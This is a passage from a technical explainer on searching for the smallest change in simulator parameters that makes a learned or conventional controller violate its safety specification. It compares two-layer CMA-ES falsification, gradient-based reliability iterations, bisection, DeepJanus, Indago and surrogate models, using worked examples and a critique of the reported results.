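where P_δ(· | s, a) is the distribution of the next state at the setting δ. This handles delays poorly. If the brakes take hold after 0.6 s instead of 0.5 s, there is one step in which the nominal car slows by 0.784 m/s and the delayed car doesn't slow at all. With a delay of 1.0 s there are five such steps, but the largest difference in speed is still 0.784 m/s. The maximum would treat both delays as equally far from nominal, although the car stops in time with the first and not with the second.

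Adding the differences over a run separates them, giving 0.784 and 3.92 m/s, but the engineer must then choose which run to use. The states the controller visits at nominal settings are a natural choice, but a controller that never skids at the nominal friction would give no data on how the two systems differ in a skid. The maximum has the opposite weakness, because a state the controller never reaches can determine the whole distance.

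Even a well-chosen distance between dynamics measures only how differently the systems move. The controller may correct a small error at every step, or the errors may build up until the car leaves the road, so the search still has to simulate the controller at each deviation to find out which happens.

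## Searching in two layers with a simulator

To find the nearest violation, Zhang and colleagues put one search inside another. The outer search chooses parameter values, and the inner search looks for the worst run at those values.

### The algorithm step by step

The designer supplies a simulator, a finished controller, a specification in signal temporal logic and a parameter domain. The program then works as follows:

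1. Propose a batch of deviations from the domain.
2. For each deviation δ, set the simulator's parameters to the values in δ.
3. Run the inner search on that simulator. It tries different starting states or inputs and returns the lowest robustness value it finds, written γ. This is an estimate of Γ(δ), and it is too high if the search misses the worst run.
4. Compute a score v = f(δ, γ), which depends on whether δ causes a violation and how far it is from nominal. Lower scores are better.
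5. Update the best deviation found so far.
6. Give all the scores to the outer optimiser, which proposes the next batch. Return to step 2 unless the budget has run out.

Step 3 is ordinary falsification, except that the inner search continues after it finds a violation. Most falsification tools stop there, as Zhang and colleagues explain in the 2023 version of their work. The final γ then indicates how badly the controller can fail at δ, which helps guide the outer search towards regions where violations are likely.

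The optimiser in either layer can be replaced. Zhang and colleagues chose CMA-ES, an evolutionary optimiser, for both layers, partly because it beat the other evolutionary methods in their preliminary experiments. For the outer search, they also implemented uniform random sampling, a genetic algorithm and an ant colony method.

### Scoring a deviation

The papers describe what the score f should reward but don't give a formula for it. The 2023 version describes f only as representing the constrained problem of minimising distance subject to Γ(δ) < 0. Repeating the experiment exactly therefore requires the released code.

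A simple scoring rule (an illustration, not necessarily theirs) would be:

- if γ is negative, v is the distance from δ to the nominal parameters
- if γ is zero or positive, v is 10 + γ.

The 10 can be any number larger than every distance in the domain. This rule ranks every violation above every safe setting, and nearer violations above more distant ones. It ranks safe settings by margin, smallest first, which guides the search before it has found any failure.

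Under this rule, the inner search could stop at its first violation, because the score doesn't depend on the violation's severity. The search could then use the saved simulations to test more deviations.

### One iteration of CMA-ES

CMA-ES (*covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy*) samples candidates from a normal distribution, keeps the best ones, and uses them to move and reshape the distribution. It needs no derivatives, so it suits a simulator that returns only a score.

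The method keeps track of a centre m, a step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which describes how the cloud is stretched and tilted. Each candidate is

δ = m + σ · y,

where y is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C.

Take the braking car, which must stop within 45 m and has a nominal friction of 0.8 and a nominal delay of 0.5 s. Let the search start at these values with a round cloud and a step size of 0.3, measuring each parameter as a fraction of its nominal value. Six draws might give these candidates, scored by the rule above:

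| Friction μ | Delay τ (s) | γ (m) | Distance | Score v | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.512 | 0.560 | −6.1 | 0.379 | 0.379 | 1 |
| 0.584 | 0.725 | −4.4 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.704 | 0.590 | 4.2 | 0.216 | 14.2 | 3 |
| 0.680 | 0.365 | 7.7 | 0.309 | 17.7 | 4 |
| 0.968 | 0.665 | 10.6 | 0.391 | 20.6 | 5 |
| 0.944 | 0.470 | 14.0 | 0.190 | 24.0 | 6 |

CMA-ES discards the worst three points and moves the centre to a weighted average of the others. The usual weights for a batch of six are about 64%, 28% and 8%, which puts the new centre at a friction of 0.55 and a delay of 0.61 s. The car overshoots by about 4.5 m there, so the next batch will fall on both sides of the failure boundary.

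The covariance matrix changes too. All three surviving candidates have less friction and more delay than the old centre, so the new cloud stretches slightly in that direction. Over many iterations, the cloud can line up with the failure boundary, so that more candidates fall along it.

CMA-ES sets the step size by comparing the centre's recent path with the path expected under random selection. The steps grow if the centre keeps moving in the same direction and shrink if it moves back and forth. Here the standard rules would raise the step size from 0.30 to about 0.32. Near the solution, the steps should shrink and the cloud should close in on the nearest violation, which lies just beyond a friction of 0.593 and a delay of 0.528 s.

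The usual batch size for k parameters is 4 + 3 ln k, rounded down, which gives six candidates for two parameters and eight for four. With a budget of 100 deviations, a two-parameter search runs for only about 16 iterations.

The inner search works the same way, but its candidates are starting states or inputs, and its score is the robustness value of a single run.

CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores, so multiplying all of them by 1,000 changes nothing. It has trouble when many candidates have the same score, because the ranking then gives no direction for the search. Zhang and colleagues saw this with a conventional cart-pole controller, whose robustness value stayed at its maximum across much of the safe region and then dropped abruptly at the boundary. When they varied four parameters of this system, one run of CMA-ES found no violations in 100 deviations and another found 48.

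### Why a simple sum misses mild failures

The baseline, which Zhang and colleagues call one-layer search, uses an existing falsification tool to vary the parameters and the starting state or inputs together. It minimises

distance + robustness value.

The braking car has already shown that the units of the robustness value can decide where this sum is lowest. But the sum can fail even when both quantities have sensible scales. Consider two invented violations, A and B, together with the nominal setting:

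| Setting | Distance | Robustness value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A, near and mild | 0.10 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| B, distant and severe | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

A is the right answer, but it has the worst sum, worse even than that of the nominal setting, which violates nothing. B has the best sum because its severity outweighs its distance.

Changing the weight on distance doesn't help. If the objective is w · distance + robustness value, A beats B only when w is above 1.63 and beats the nominal setting only when w is below 0.6, so no weight makes A beat both.

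A weighted sum can't select A because, on a graph of robustness value against distance, it can only select points on the lower edge of the smallest convex shape that encloses all the settings. A lies above the straight line from the nominal setting to B, so it isn't on that edge. This happens whenever the robustness value falls slowly at first and then faster, as it does for the braking car when friction drops. If the value falls quickly at first and then levels off, some weight puts the minimum at the boundary, but the engineer would have to know the slope there in advance to choose that weight.

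In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the one-layer search also failed to find small deviations that barely violated the specification, because the objective was lower for larger deviations that violated it severely.

However, the sum causes this problem, not the use of one layer. Under the scoring rule from the braking example, A scores 0.10, B scores 0.40 and the nominal setting scores 10.05, so A has the best score. A one-layer search could also apply this rule to each run. The documentation for PSY-TaLiRo, one of the two tools in the baseline, describes user-written specifications that return their own cost value, so a fairer baseline was probably possible.

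### Dividing the simulation budget

With 10,000 simulations, a one-layer search can try 10,000 different deviations, while a two-layer search that runs 100 simulations per deviation can try only 100.

The inner search is worth the extra simulations when failures are hard to trigger. Suppose the controller fails from 2% of the possible starting states at some deviation. One simulation from a random start has a 2% chance of exposing the failure, while 100 simulations from random starts have an 87% chance. A one-layer search that tries this deviation once will probably classify it as safe.

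If the worst starting state is the same for every deviation, the inner search wastes most of its simulations. For a braking car that may start at any speed from 18 to 20 m/s, the worst start is always 20 m/s. A one-layer search can find this once and then search mainly over friction and delay, but the two-layer search has to find it again for each of its 100 deviations. An engineer could reduce the waste by starting each inner search from the worst state found for a neighbouring deviation.

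Zhang and colleagues argue that a two-layer search can find nearby violations even in complex systems whose robustness value has many local minima. They expect a one-layer search of such systems to settle in one of these minima without exploring much of the domain. They also want to guide the outer search with information that makes sense only when comparing deviations, which would be hard to include in a single objective.

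### Comparing whole runs

One such piece of information is how much the controller's behaviour has changed. The robustness value depends on the worst moment of a run, so two deviations can have nearly the same γ even if the rest of their runs look quite different. Zhang and colleagues compare the whole worst run at δ with the whole worst run at the nominal parameters, using the *cosine similarity*

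(Tr_δ · Tr_δ0) / (‖Tr_δ‖ ‖Tr_δ0‖),

where Tr is a run written as one long list of numbers. The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

A learned controller may overfit to details of the simulator in which it was trained, so its worst run should look less familiar as the deviation grows. A low similarity would then be an early sign of trouble. The outer search adds the similarity to γ to compute the score, which favours deviations where the controller behaves unusually.

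Their example uses two deviations of CarRun, the simulated racing car:

| Turn multiplier | Speed multiplier | Distance | γ | Similarity | γ + similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.566 | 0.409 | 0.190 | 0.130 | 0.900 | 1.030 |
| 15.136 | 0.447 | 0.184 | 0.125 | 0.995 | 1.120 |

Neither setting violates the specification. The lower row's setting is slightly nearer to nominal and has slightly less margin, so a search guided by distance and γ would rank it first. The heuristic ranks the upper row's setting first, because the gap in similarity is 19 times the gap in γ. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the upper row's direction is more likely to lead to a violation.

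That may be true, but the pair doesn't show it. A test would have to continue in both directions until the controller fails and compare the distances, and the paper doesn't report one.

The formula itself can also mislead the search. These small invented runs show how:

- **A larger drift in the same pattern.** Suppose the car's sideways position is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 m in the nominal run, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 m in the other. The similarity is exactly 1, although the second car drifts three times as far.
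- **One large quantity hides a small one.** Suppose the lists also contain the distance along the track, which is 10, 20 and 30 m in both runs. If the nominal car stays in the middle while the other drifts sideways by 0, 0.5 and 1 m, the similarity is 0.9996. The second car may have left the track by then.
- **Mirror images.** If the worst nominal run drifts left and the worst run at δ drifts right by the same amounts, the similarity of their sideways positions is −1, even though both have the same margin.

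Unusual behaviour can also be safer. At a friction of 1.0, the braking car stops after about 30 m, compared with 35.5 m at nominal friction, so a lower similarity wouldn't indicate danger in this case.

Scaling is also a problem, because the similarity always lies between −1 and 1 while γ has the units of the specification. The similarity dominates the total when γ is around 0.1, as in CarRun, but would hardly matter if γ were around 50.

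These weaknesses can waste simulations but can't produce a false violation, as long as the program checks only the sign of γ. If it checked the total instead, a violation with γ = −0.02 and a similarity of 0.98 would look safe.

### Six systems

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on six systems with learned controllers. The parameters in this table are those that the benchmark allows an engineer to change:

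| System | Requirement | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | keep the pole's angle and the cart's position within limits | mass of cart, mass of pole, length of pole, pushing force |
| LunarLander | avoid tilting too far, and approach the target while descending | wind, turbulence, gravity |
| CarCircle | drive around a circle without crossing the walls | force, speed multiplier, steering multiplier |
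| CarRun | stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit | speed multiplier, steering multiplier |
| Adaptive cruise control | keep a safe distance from the car ahead | mass of the car, minimum and maximum acceleration of the car ahead |
| Water tank | keep the water level close to its target | inflow rate, outflow rate |

The published runs seem to have varied only two parameters at a time. For four of the systems, the number of violations, the closest distance and the average distance all match the two-parameter runs that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023.

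For the Simulink models (adaptive cruise control and the water tank), the one-layer baseline used Verimag's *Breach*, a Matlab toolbox that computes robustness values and searches for violations. For the other four, it used the Python toolbox introduced in *PSY-TaLiRo* (2021), which lets users replace both the optimiser and the program that evaluates the formula.

Each method ran three times on each system, with 10,000 simulations per run. The two-layer search divided its 10,000 simulations among 100 deviations, with 100 simulations each. Simulation took up nearly all the computing time, so the methods had comparable run times. At one second per simulation, a run takes just under three hours, and at one minute it takes about a week.

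These are the smallest distances that each method found in its three runs:

| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with the similarity heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| LunarLander | no violation found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| CarCircle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |
| Adaptive cruise control | could not run | 0.110 | 0.138 |
| Water tank | 0.299 | 0.296 | 0.319 |

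The distances are normalised, so they can only be compared within a row. Two-layer search did better than one-layer search on all four systems where both found violations, by 29% on CarCircle and 1% on the water tank. On adaptive cruise control, the one-layer tool couldn't represent the parameters the researchers wanted to vary.

The heuristic found a closer violation than plain CMA-ES in four systems and a more distant one in two. It also found more violations in five of the six systems, but their average distance rose in four. In CarCircle, for example, the closest distance fell from 0.102 to 0.068 while the average rose from 0.219 to 0.454. The higher averages fit the heuristic's design, which rewards behaviour unlike the nominal run, because such behaviour is more common far from the nominal parameters.

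The number of violations is a poor measure of success here. On the water tank, the one-layer search found 300 violations and the two-layer search found 54, yet the closest violation each found was at almost the same distance. A search that closes in on the failure boundary will test many settings just on the safe side of it, which don't count as violations.

### What three runs can support

Every violation in the table occurs in the simulator, so each distance is a valid upper bound on d*. For CarCircle, d* is at most 0.068. It is harder to tell whether one method is generally better than another, because the table gives only the best of three runs and no measure of spread.

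The 2023 version gives the closest distance in each run for CMA-ES and for an outer search that picked deviations uniformly at random. The random outer search still used CMA-ES as its inner search.

| System | CMA-ES, three runs | Random outer search, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.30, 0.28, 0.31 | 0.34, 0.26, 0.28 |
| LunarLander | 0.08, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.18, 0.13, 0.05 |
| CarCircle | 0.16, 0.10, 0.16 | 0.23, 0.26, 0.13 |
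| CarRun | 0.14, 0.21, 0.15 | 0.22, 0.19, 0.15 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.13, 0.11, 0.17 | 0.15, 0.25, 0.21 |
| Water tank | 0.43, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.39, 0.34, 0.37 |

The runs vary a lot. CarCircle had the largest margin between one layer and two, but that margin comes from a single run. In the other two runs, the two-layer search got no closer than 0.16, which is farther than the one-layer search's best result of 0.143. For the water tank, three runs of the same method differed by as much as 0.13, so a difference of 0.003 between methods means nothing. (The CarRun and water tank runs are not the ones behind the later table, so they only indicate how large the spread can be.)

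With three independent runs, the range from the lowest to the highest result contains the method's median only 75% of the time, compared with 97% for six runs. The original comparison therefore can't give a precise estimate of how much closer one method gets on any single system.

Taken together, the results across systems are moderate evidence for the two-layer method. If one layer and two were equally good, two layers would win all four comparisons one time in 16, or all five one time in 32 if LunarLander counts as a win. The evidence for the heuristic is much weaker, because a useless heuristic would win at least four of six comparisons about a third of the time.

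It is also unclear what caused the improvement over one layer. The methods differed in their number of layers and probably also in their objective, since the baseline minimised the simple sum. On the four Python systems they also differed in their optimiser. Zhang and colleagues ran the baseline there with dual annealing, which makes random jumps and sometimes accepts a worse setting to escape a local minimum. The water tank is the only completed comparison in which both methods used CMA-ES, and there the difference almost vanished. One system is too few to draw a conclusion from, but much of the gain could have come from the optimiser.

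On cart-pole, LunarLander and CarCircle, even a random outer search found a closer violation than the one-layer search did. Random search doesn't choose deviations cleverly, so the thorough inner search, or the absence of the simple sum, probably matters a good deal. To separate these effects, someone would have to run a one-layer search with a better objective and the same optimiser, preferably many times.

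### Learned and conventional controllers

The 2023 experiments also included conventional controllers for some of the same systems. For each system, the closest violation that either outer search found was:

| System | Conventional controller | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| LunarLander | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Water tank | 0.06 | 0.30 |

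Zhang and colleagues observed that the conventional controllers had larger safe regions on cart-pole, LunarLander and adaptive cruise control. The distances agree with this for cart-pole and cruise control but not for LunarLander, where both controllers have a violation very close to nominal. This can happen because a larger safe region doesn't have to extend farther in every direction.

They also noticed that the robustness value often declined smoothly for conventional controllers but more abruptly for learned ones. In the cruise control system, for example, the learned controller's value dropped suddenly at a particular maximum acceleration of the car ahead. They suggest designers might aim for controllers whose performance degrades gradually, which would also make the nearest failure easier to find.

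### More than two parameters

Random search does fairly well in these experiments partly because there are only two parameters to search. If the nominal point is at the centre of the domain and distances are scaled by the domain's width, a disc of radius 0.26 covers 21% of the domain, so about 21 of 100 random deviations land inside it. With eight parameters, a ball of the same radius covers less than one part in 10,000 of the domain, so 100 random deviations will almost certainly miss it.

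In tests by Zhang and colleagues with three or four parameters, the best of three CMA-ES runs found a closer counterexample than the best of three random runs for all four learned controllers. The advantage was small, from 0.01 to 0.09, and they did not test eight parameters. With eight, CMA-ES would have to adapt a covariance matrix with 36 separate entries, using the scores of only 100 deviations.

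## Other ways to reach the nearest failure: gradients, boundary pairs and learned models

The two-layer search needs only a score for each deviation, so it works with almost any simulator, but it takes 10,000 simulations to test 100 deviations. An engineer with a little more information can often use fewer. The slope of the safety margin shows roughly where the failure boundary lies. If one setting passes and another fails, there must be a boundary somewhere between them. Engineers can also use old simulation results to train a model that takes much less computation to search than the simulator.

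### Jumping to a flat approximation

Structural engineers often look for the design point, the failure closest to nominal in standard deviations, with the *Hasofer-Lind-Rackwitz-Fiessler iteration*. It replaces the curved failure boundary with a flat one and jumps to the closest point on it:

1. Start at the nominal setting, u = 0, with every parameter measured in standard deviations.
2. Compute the margin G(u) and its gradient g, which lists how fast the margin changes with each parameter.
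3. Assume that the margin keeps changing at this rate everywhere. It then reaches zero on a flat surface.
4. Move to the point on that surface closest to the nominal setting, which is u_new = (g·u − G(u)) g / ‖g‖².
5. Repeat from step 2 until u hardly moves and the margin is close to zero.

For the braking car, with standard deviations of 0.08 for friction and 0.25 s for the delay, the margin in metres is

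G(u) = 35 − 5u₂ − 20.41/(0.8 + 0.08u₁).

At the nominal setting the gradient is (2.55, −5), so one standard deviation of extra delay reduces the margin about twice as much as one standard deviation of lost friction. After the first jump, the friction component rises and the gradient becomes (2.99, −5), because losing friction reduces the margin more on a road that is already slippery. The second jump therefore moves slightly towards less friction and less delay.

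| Setting | Friction μ | Delay τ (s) | Margin (m) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.500 | 9.49 | 0 |
| After one jump | 0.739 | 0.876 | −0.16 | 1.691 |
| After two jumps | 0.732 | 0.856 | −0.002 | 1.659 |
| Design point | 0.731 | 0.854 | 0 | 1.658 |

Without a formula for the margin, the engineer can estimate the gradient by changing one parameter at a time. For k parameters, each jump then takes k + 1 evaluations of the margin, so the two jumps above take six. If each evaluation requires an inner search of 100 runs, the total is 600. If one starting state is clearly the worst, she can avoid most of these runs by holding that state fixed while she changes the parameters, because each slope then takes only one extra run.

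The iteration works best when the margin has an explicit formula. *A Bayesian Surrogate Constitutive Model to Estimate Failure Probability of Rubber-Like Materials* (Ghaderi, Morovati and Dargazany, 2020) applies the first-order reliability method to two adhesives. It builds the margin from a stress formula with three fitted weights, so the margin's slopes are easy to compute.

DeepFool, an early method for finding small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, uses the same flat approximation. Its parameters are the pixel values, and it computes all the slopes at once from the network's equations. Each later step goes to the point closest to the current image, not the original one, and the method stops as soon as the label changes. In the braking car example, it would stop after the first jump, at a distance of 1.69 instead of 1.66.

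### Where the jumps go wrong

Das Neves Carneiro and Conceição António warn that gradient methods often diverge when there are many parameters, the boundary is strongly curved, or the margin isn't smooth.

Strong curvature can make the jumps oscillate. Suppose a controller fails when u₁ exceeds 2 + 0.5u₂². The failure region narrows towards the nominal setting, and its tip at (2, 0) is the nearest failure. From a start at (0, 0.1), the jumps land on alternate sides of the tip, farther out each time, until they settle into switching between (1, 0.82) and (1, −0.82). Both settings are safe, and their distance from the nominal setting is 1.29, well below the true minimum of 2. An engineer can detect this by checking whether the margin at the final setting is zero. Taking only half of each jump makes the search converge here, because each step near the tip then halves the sideways error.

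The iteration can also stop at a failure that isn't the nearest, as the sampling method did in Breitung's test. If the margins of his two requirements are 5 − u₁ and 40 + 10u₂, the robustness value at the nominal setting depends only on the first, and so does its slope. The iteration reaches the failure at u₁ = 5 in one jump and stops there, although there is a closer one at u₂ = −4. Starting from several settings reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

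Some simulators give no usable slope. If the robustness value stays at its maximum throughout the safe region, the gradient there is zero and the formula divides by zero. Noise in the inner search can also give the estimated slope the wrong sign. For example, lowering the braking car's friction by 0.001 reduces the margin by about 3 cm, but the search might miss the worst run by 5 cm at one of the two settings. A larger change in friction reduces the effect of this error on the estimate but gives a cruder slope.

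Das Neves Carneiro and Conceição António avoid gradients by splitting each setting into a direction and a distance from nominal. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, looks for good directions. For each direction, a repair step adjusts the distance until the margin reaches zero. If the margin is g₀ at the nominal setting and g at the current one, the distance changes by

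Δ · (2^(|g|/g₀) − 1),

outwards if the current setting is safe and inwards if it fails. The steps start at length Δ and shrink to nothing at the boundary. Directions that never reach a failure get a low score, and the search gradually concentrates on the region where the others point.

The method needs only the value of the margin. Das Neves Carneiro and Conceição António prove that the repair step converges if the margin falls steadily along the direction and Δ is small enough. The proof does not apply if the margin falls, rises and falls again along a direction, and a long step may then jump over the closer failure. In earlier work, they checked the whole algorithm on 42 composite shell designs with known reliability indices.

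### Closing in from both sides

Bisection uses only whether each test passes or fails, not the size of the margin. The engineer takes one setting that passes and one that fails, and tests the point halfway between them. The midpoint replaces whichever end had the same result, which halves the gap.

At the nominal delay, the braking car passes at a friction of 0.8 and fails at 0.4. The first midpoint, 0.6, passes and the next, 0.5, fails. After nine halvings, the limit lies between 0.5828 and 0.5836. Narrowing a gap of width L to ε takes log₂(L/ε) tests, rounded up, plus two for the endpoints. A precision of 0.001 therefore takes 11 tests here, while lowering friction from 0.8 in steps of 0.001 would take more than 200. Making the result a thousand times more precise takes ten more tests.

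If the starting state can vary, each test needs its own inner search, and one wrong verdict makes the result wrong. For example, if the inner search misses the violation at a friction of 0.5, bisection continues between 0.4 and 0.5, where every setting fails. It ends just below 0.5, and the engineer believes that friction can safely drop by 38%, when the correct figure is 27%.

Bisection also misleads when failures aren't monotone, meaning the controller fails at some deviation but passes at a larger one in the same direction. Suppose the car's anti-lock system has a fault that makes it fail at frictions from 0.70 to 0.72, as well as below 0.583. The first midpoint, 0.6, still passes, so bisection tests nothing between 0.6 and 0.8. It reports a limit of 0.583 and misses a failure only 10% below nominal. The setting it returns is a violation, but not the nearest one. Testing every 0.02 from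 0.8 downwards would find this fault after five or six tests, and bisection could then locate its edge. A narrower band of failures could still fall between the test points.

The engineer also has to choose a search direction. If the boundary is flat, searching 30° away from the best direction overestimates the distance by 15%. With two parameters, one random direction in six falls within 30° of the best one, but with eight parameters only about one in 800 does. Bisection is therefore more useful for refining a failure than for finding the right combination of parameters.

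### Pairs along the whole boundary

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, a program that looks for boundary pairs in many directions at once by evolving a population of pairs of similar inputs. Each pair starts as two copies of an input that the system handles correctly, with a small change to one copy. The program then repeatedly changes one member or the other. It changes the control points of a drawn curve instead of individual pixels, so a changed digit still looks handwritten and a changed road still looks like a road.

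Two scores guide the evolution. The first is higher for pairs whose members are close together and that differ from the pairs already saved. The second is the product of the two members' margins, which is positive if both pass or both fail. The goal is a negative product, which means that one member passes and the other fails, so the boundary runs between them.

Riccio and Tonella tested DeepJanus on a good and a poor version of two systems: a classifier of handwritten digits and a neural network that steers a simulated car. The poor driving network had learned from a single winding road, and the good one from that road and 30 varied ones. To judge whether the failures mattered, they compared the roads with American highway guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at the car's speed of 15 mph. They also asked people to read the misclassified digits.

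| Failing inputs at the boundary | Good version | Poor version |
|---|---|---|
| Roads that follow the guidelines | 1 of 142 | 56 of 229 |
| Digits that people read correctly | 69 of 90 | 82 of 90 |

All but one of the roads on which the good driving network failed were unacceptable designs, and the sharpest curve on the exception had a radius only 0.4 feet above the minimum. The result for the digits is less reassuring, because people could read most of the images that the good classifier got wrong, even though it was 99.1% accurate on ordinary test images. But they were less sure of their answers than they were with the poor classifier's images.

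Riccio and Tonella also compared how far the boundary lies from a simple reference input, such as a straight road. The failing roads averaged a distance of 57.2 for the good network and 55.6 for the poor one. They call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.093 is above their threshold of 0.05. For the passing roads in the same pairs, the difference is significant, with a p-value of 0.018. An average over pairs that the program is designed to spread out is a poor guide to the minimum deviation distance, since one very close failure would hardly change it. The closest failing input across all the pairs gives a better estimate.

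### When the controller keeps learning

Some systems continue to learn in service, so their failure boundary can move. Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, look for the *adaptation frontier*, which separates environments a learning agent can adapt to from those it can't. They retrain the agent several times in each environment, and it passes if more than half of the attempts reach a required score.

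Because one test takes several training sessions, Biagiola and Tonella rule out evolutionary search as too expensive. Their program first makes the environment harder in large steps until the agent fails to adapt, and then narrows the gap by bisection. In their illustration, an agent balances a pole on a cart. The original cart has a mass of 1 and the pole a mass of 0.1, and the agent can't adapt to masses of 10 and 4. The program halves the gap for one parameter at a time:

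| Cart mass | Pole mass | Successful attempts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 4.0 | 1 of 3 | fails to adapt |
| 5.5 | 2.05 | 2 of 3 | adapts |

These two settings form a boundary pair if the engineer accepts a wide gap. If the engineer wants a narrower gap, the program continues until the parameter values in the pair differ by, for example, 5% on average. It also tests each successfully adapted agent in the original environment again, because an agent that has learned to handle a heavy cart may have forgotten how to handle the light one.

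The program runs fewer tests by assuming that a heavier cart or pole never makes the task easier. If the agent fails at one setting, the program counts every setting with an equal or heavier cart and an equal or heavier pole as a failure without testing it. This would hide any exception to the assumption, and it spreads errors from one test to other settings. For example, an agent with a 60% chance of adapting should pass, but it fails a test of three attempts 35% of the time, and the program would then count all the harder settings as failures too.

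### Learning the boundary from past runs

A *surrogate* is a fast model that uses earlier runs to predict what the simulator would return at an untested setting. A Gaussian process, one common choice, predicts the margin and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which is larger far from tested settings.

A search for the nearest failure could test the closest setting whose margin might plausibly be negative. Suppose a surrogate makes these (invented) predictions:

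| Setting | Distance | Predicted margin (m) | Standard error (m) | Margin minus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| C | 0.30 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −2.0 |

C is the only predicted failure, but B is closer to nominal and might fail, so the engineer simulates B first. If B fails, she has found a violation closer to nominal than C. If B passes, the result reduces the surrogate's uncertainty about nearby settings, and the search moves outwards.

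Bayesian safety validation similarly fits a surrogate to past results, but it aims to estimate the probability of failure as well as find the most likely failure, which is the design point when the parameters are independent and normal. It chooses three kinds of new test: settings where the surrogate is most uncertain, settings near its predicted boundary, and settings where it predicts failure.

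Fitting a standard Gaussian process to ten times as many runs takes about a thousand times as much computation. With many parameters, there may also be too few runs near any given setting for a useful prediction.

### Failures left over from training

Training an agent in varied simulated environments produces a record of its successes and failures. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents a tool, Indago, that reuses this record to train a small neural network that predicts from the starting configuration whether the agent will fail. Indago leaves out the earliest episodes, when the agent acted almost at random and failed nearly everywhere. It then searches for the configuration with the highest predicted chance of failure and runs the real agent only on that one.

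Unlike the simulator, the surrogate has a usable gradient, so Indago can identify which parameter affects the prediction most and change that one. An engineer could use the same gradient for the flat-approximation jumps, as long as she confirms the result in the simulator.

Biagiola and Tonella tested the tool on a parking car, a walking humanoid robot and a car on a race track. Each search method proposed 100 configurations per trial, in ten trials. Indago found 50% more failures than an earlier method, which generates many random configurations and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. It did so even though the surrogate was often wrong on episodes it hadn't seen in training:

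| Task | Predicted failures that were real | Real failures that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 62% | 48% |
| Driving | 25% | 12% |

The surrogate is accurate enough for choosing what to simulate, because a false alarm only wastes a run, but not for declaring the region around the nominal parameters safe, because it missed between half and almost nine-tenths of the failures.

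Indago searches for likely failures without accounting for their distance from nominal. A distance penalty would be easy to add, but the training data might not cover the relevant settings. If the agent always trained at a friction of 0.8, the data contains no information about 0.7. The failures in the data also come from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, and some occurred while it was deliberately trying random actions.

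### Eight parameters and a robot arm

Kim uses many more simulations to model the failure boundary of robot arms that pick up and place objects. In the main tests, a scripted program rather than a learned policy controls a Franka Panda, an arm with a two-finger gripper. Eight parameters vary: friction; the object's mass, size, shape, centre of mass and placement; the number of obstacles; and the error in the arm's joint positions.

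The first stage spreads 10,000 simulations of the Franka arm evenly over the whole domain. The program then divides the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and keeps the stretch where the success rate is between 30% and 70%. The second stage runs 10,000 more simulations within these narrower ranges, 30% of them at low friction and high mass, where success falls most steeply. Another 10,000 runs test a second arm, a UR5e with a suction gripper, on only five parameters. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

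The Franka arm succeeded in 33.3% of the runs in the first stage and 63.9% in the second. Kim fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical model of the chance of failure, to the combined results. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success, was 0.780, compared with 0.754 using the first stage alone. Random guessing would give 0.5.

This is weak evidence that concentrating on the boundary helps. The larger model had twice as much data, so some improvement was likely wherever the extra runs were. Kim also lists an AUC of 0.754 for 20,000 evenly spread runs, but this matches the first-stage figure, and the paper reports no separate experiment behind it. Only 31% of the second-stage runs landed in the zone with 30% to 70% success, while Kim expected about 40% from spreading them evenly over the narrowed ranges, possibly because the program analyzes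 one parameter at a time. A friction value can have a 50% success rate because runs with light objects almost always succeed and runs with heavy ones almost always fail, with few borderline cases.

A simple model does make the boundary easy to read. For friction and mass alone, Kim finds that the arm succeeds half of the time at a friction of

μ = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m),

where m is the object's mass in kilograms. If an engineer assumes a friction of 0.6 and a mass of 0.1 kg, success falls to 50% when friction drops to 0.43 or when the mass rises to about 0.59 kg. She can then choose a scaling and calculate the nearest point on the curve without any further simulations. (Kim's text gives a critical friction of 0.62 for a 1 kg object, but the equation gives 0.82.)

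This boundary allows half the runs to fail, so it is much more lenient than strict satisfaction. It also averages over the other six parameters, so it might not apply to a particular object. Kim's paper is a company preprint, and the tests haven't yet included a real robot.

### Choosing and combining the methods

| Method | Settings tested | With more parameters | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
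| Flat approximation | k + 1 per jump | cost grows in proportion to k, or hardly at all if the simulator supplies gradients | a smooth margin |
| Bisection | about 10 per direction | the right direction becomes hard to find | only pass or fail |
| DeepJanus | about 1,200 roads per run in the driving test | needs a larger population to cover the boundary | a margin and a way to make realistic changes |
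| Indago | 100 per trial, after training | depends on what the training record covers | the training record |
| Kim's two stages | 20,000 for the Franka arm | runs become sparse | only pass or fail |

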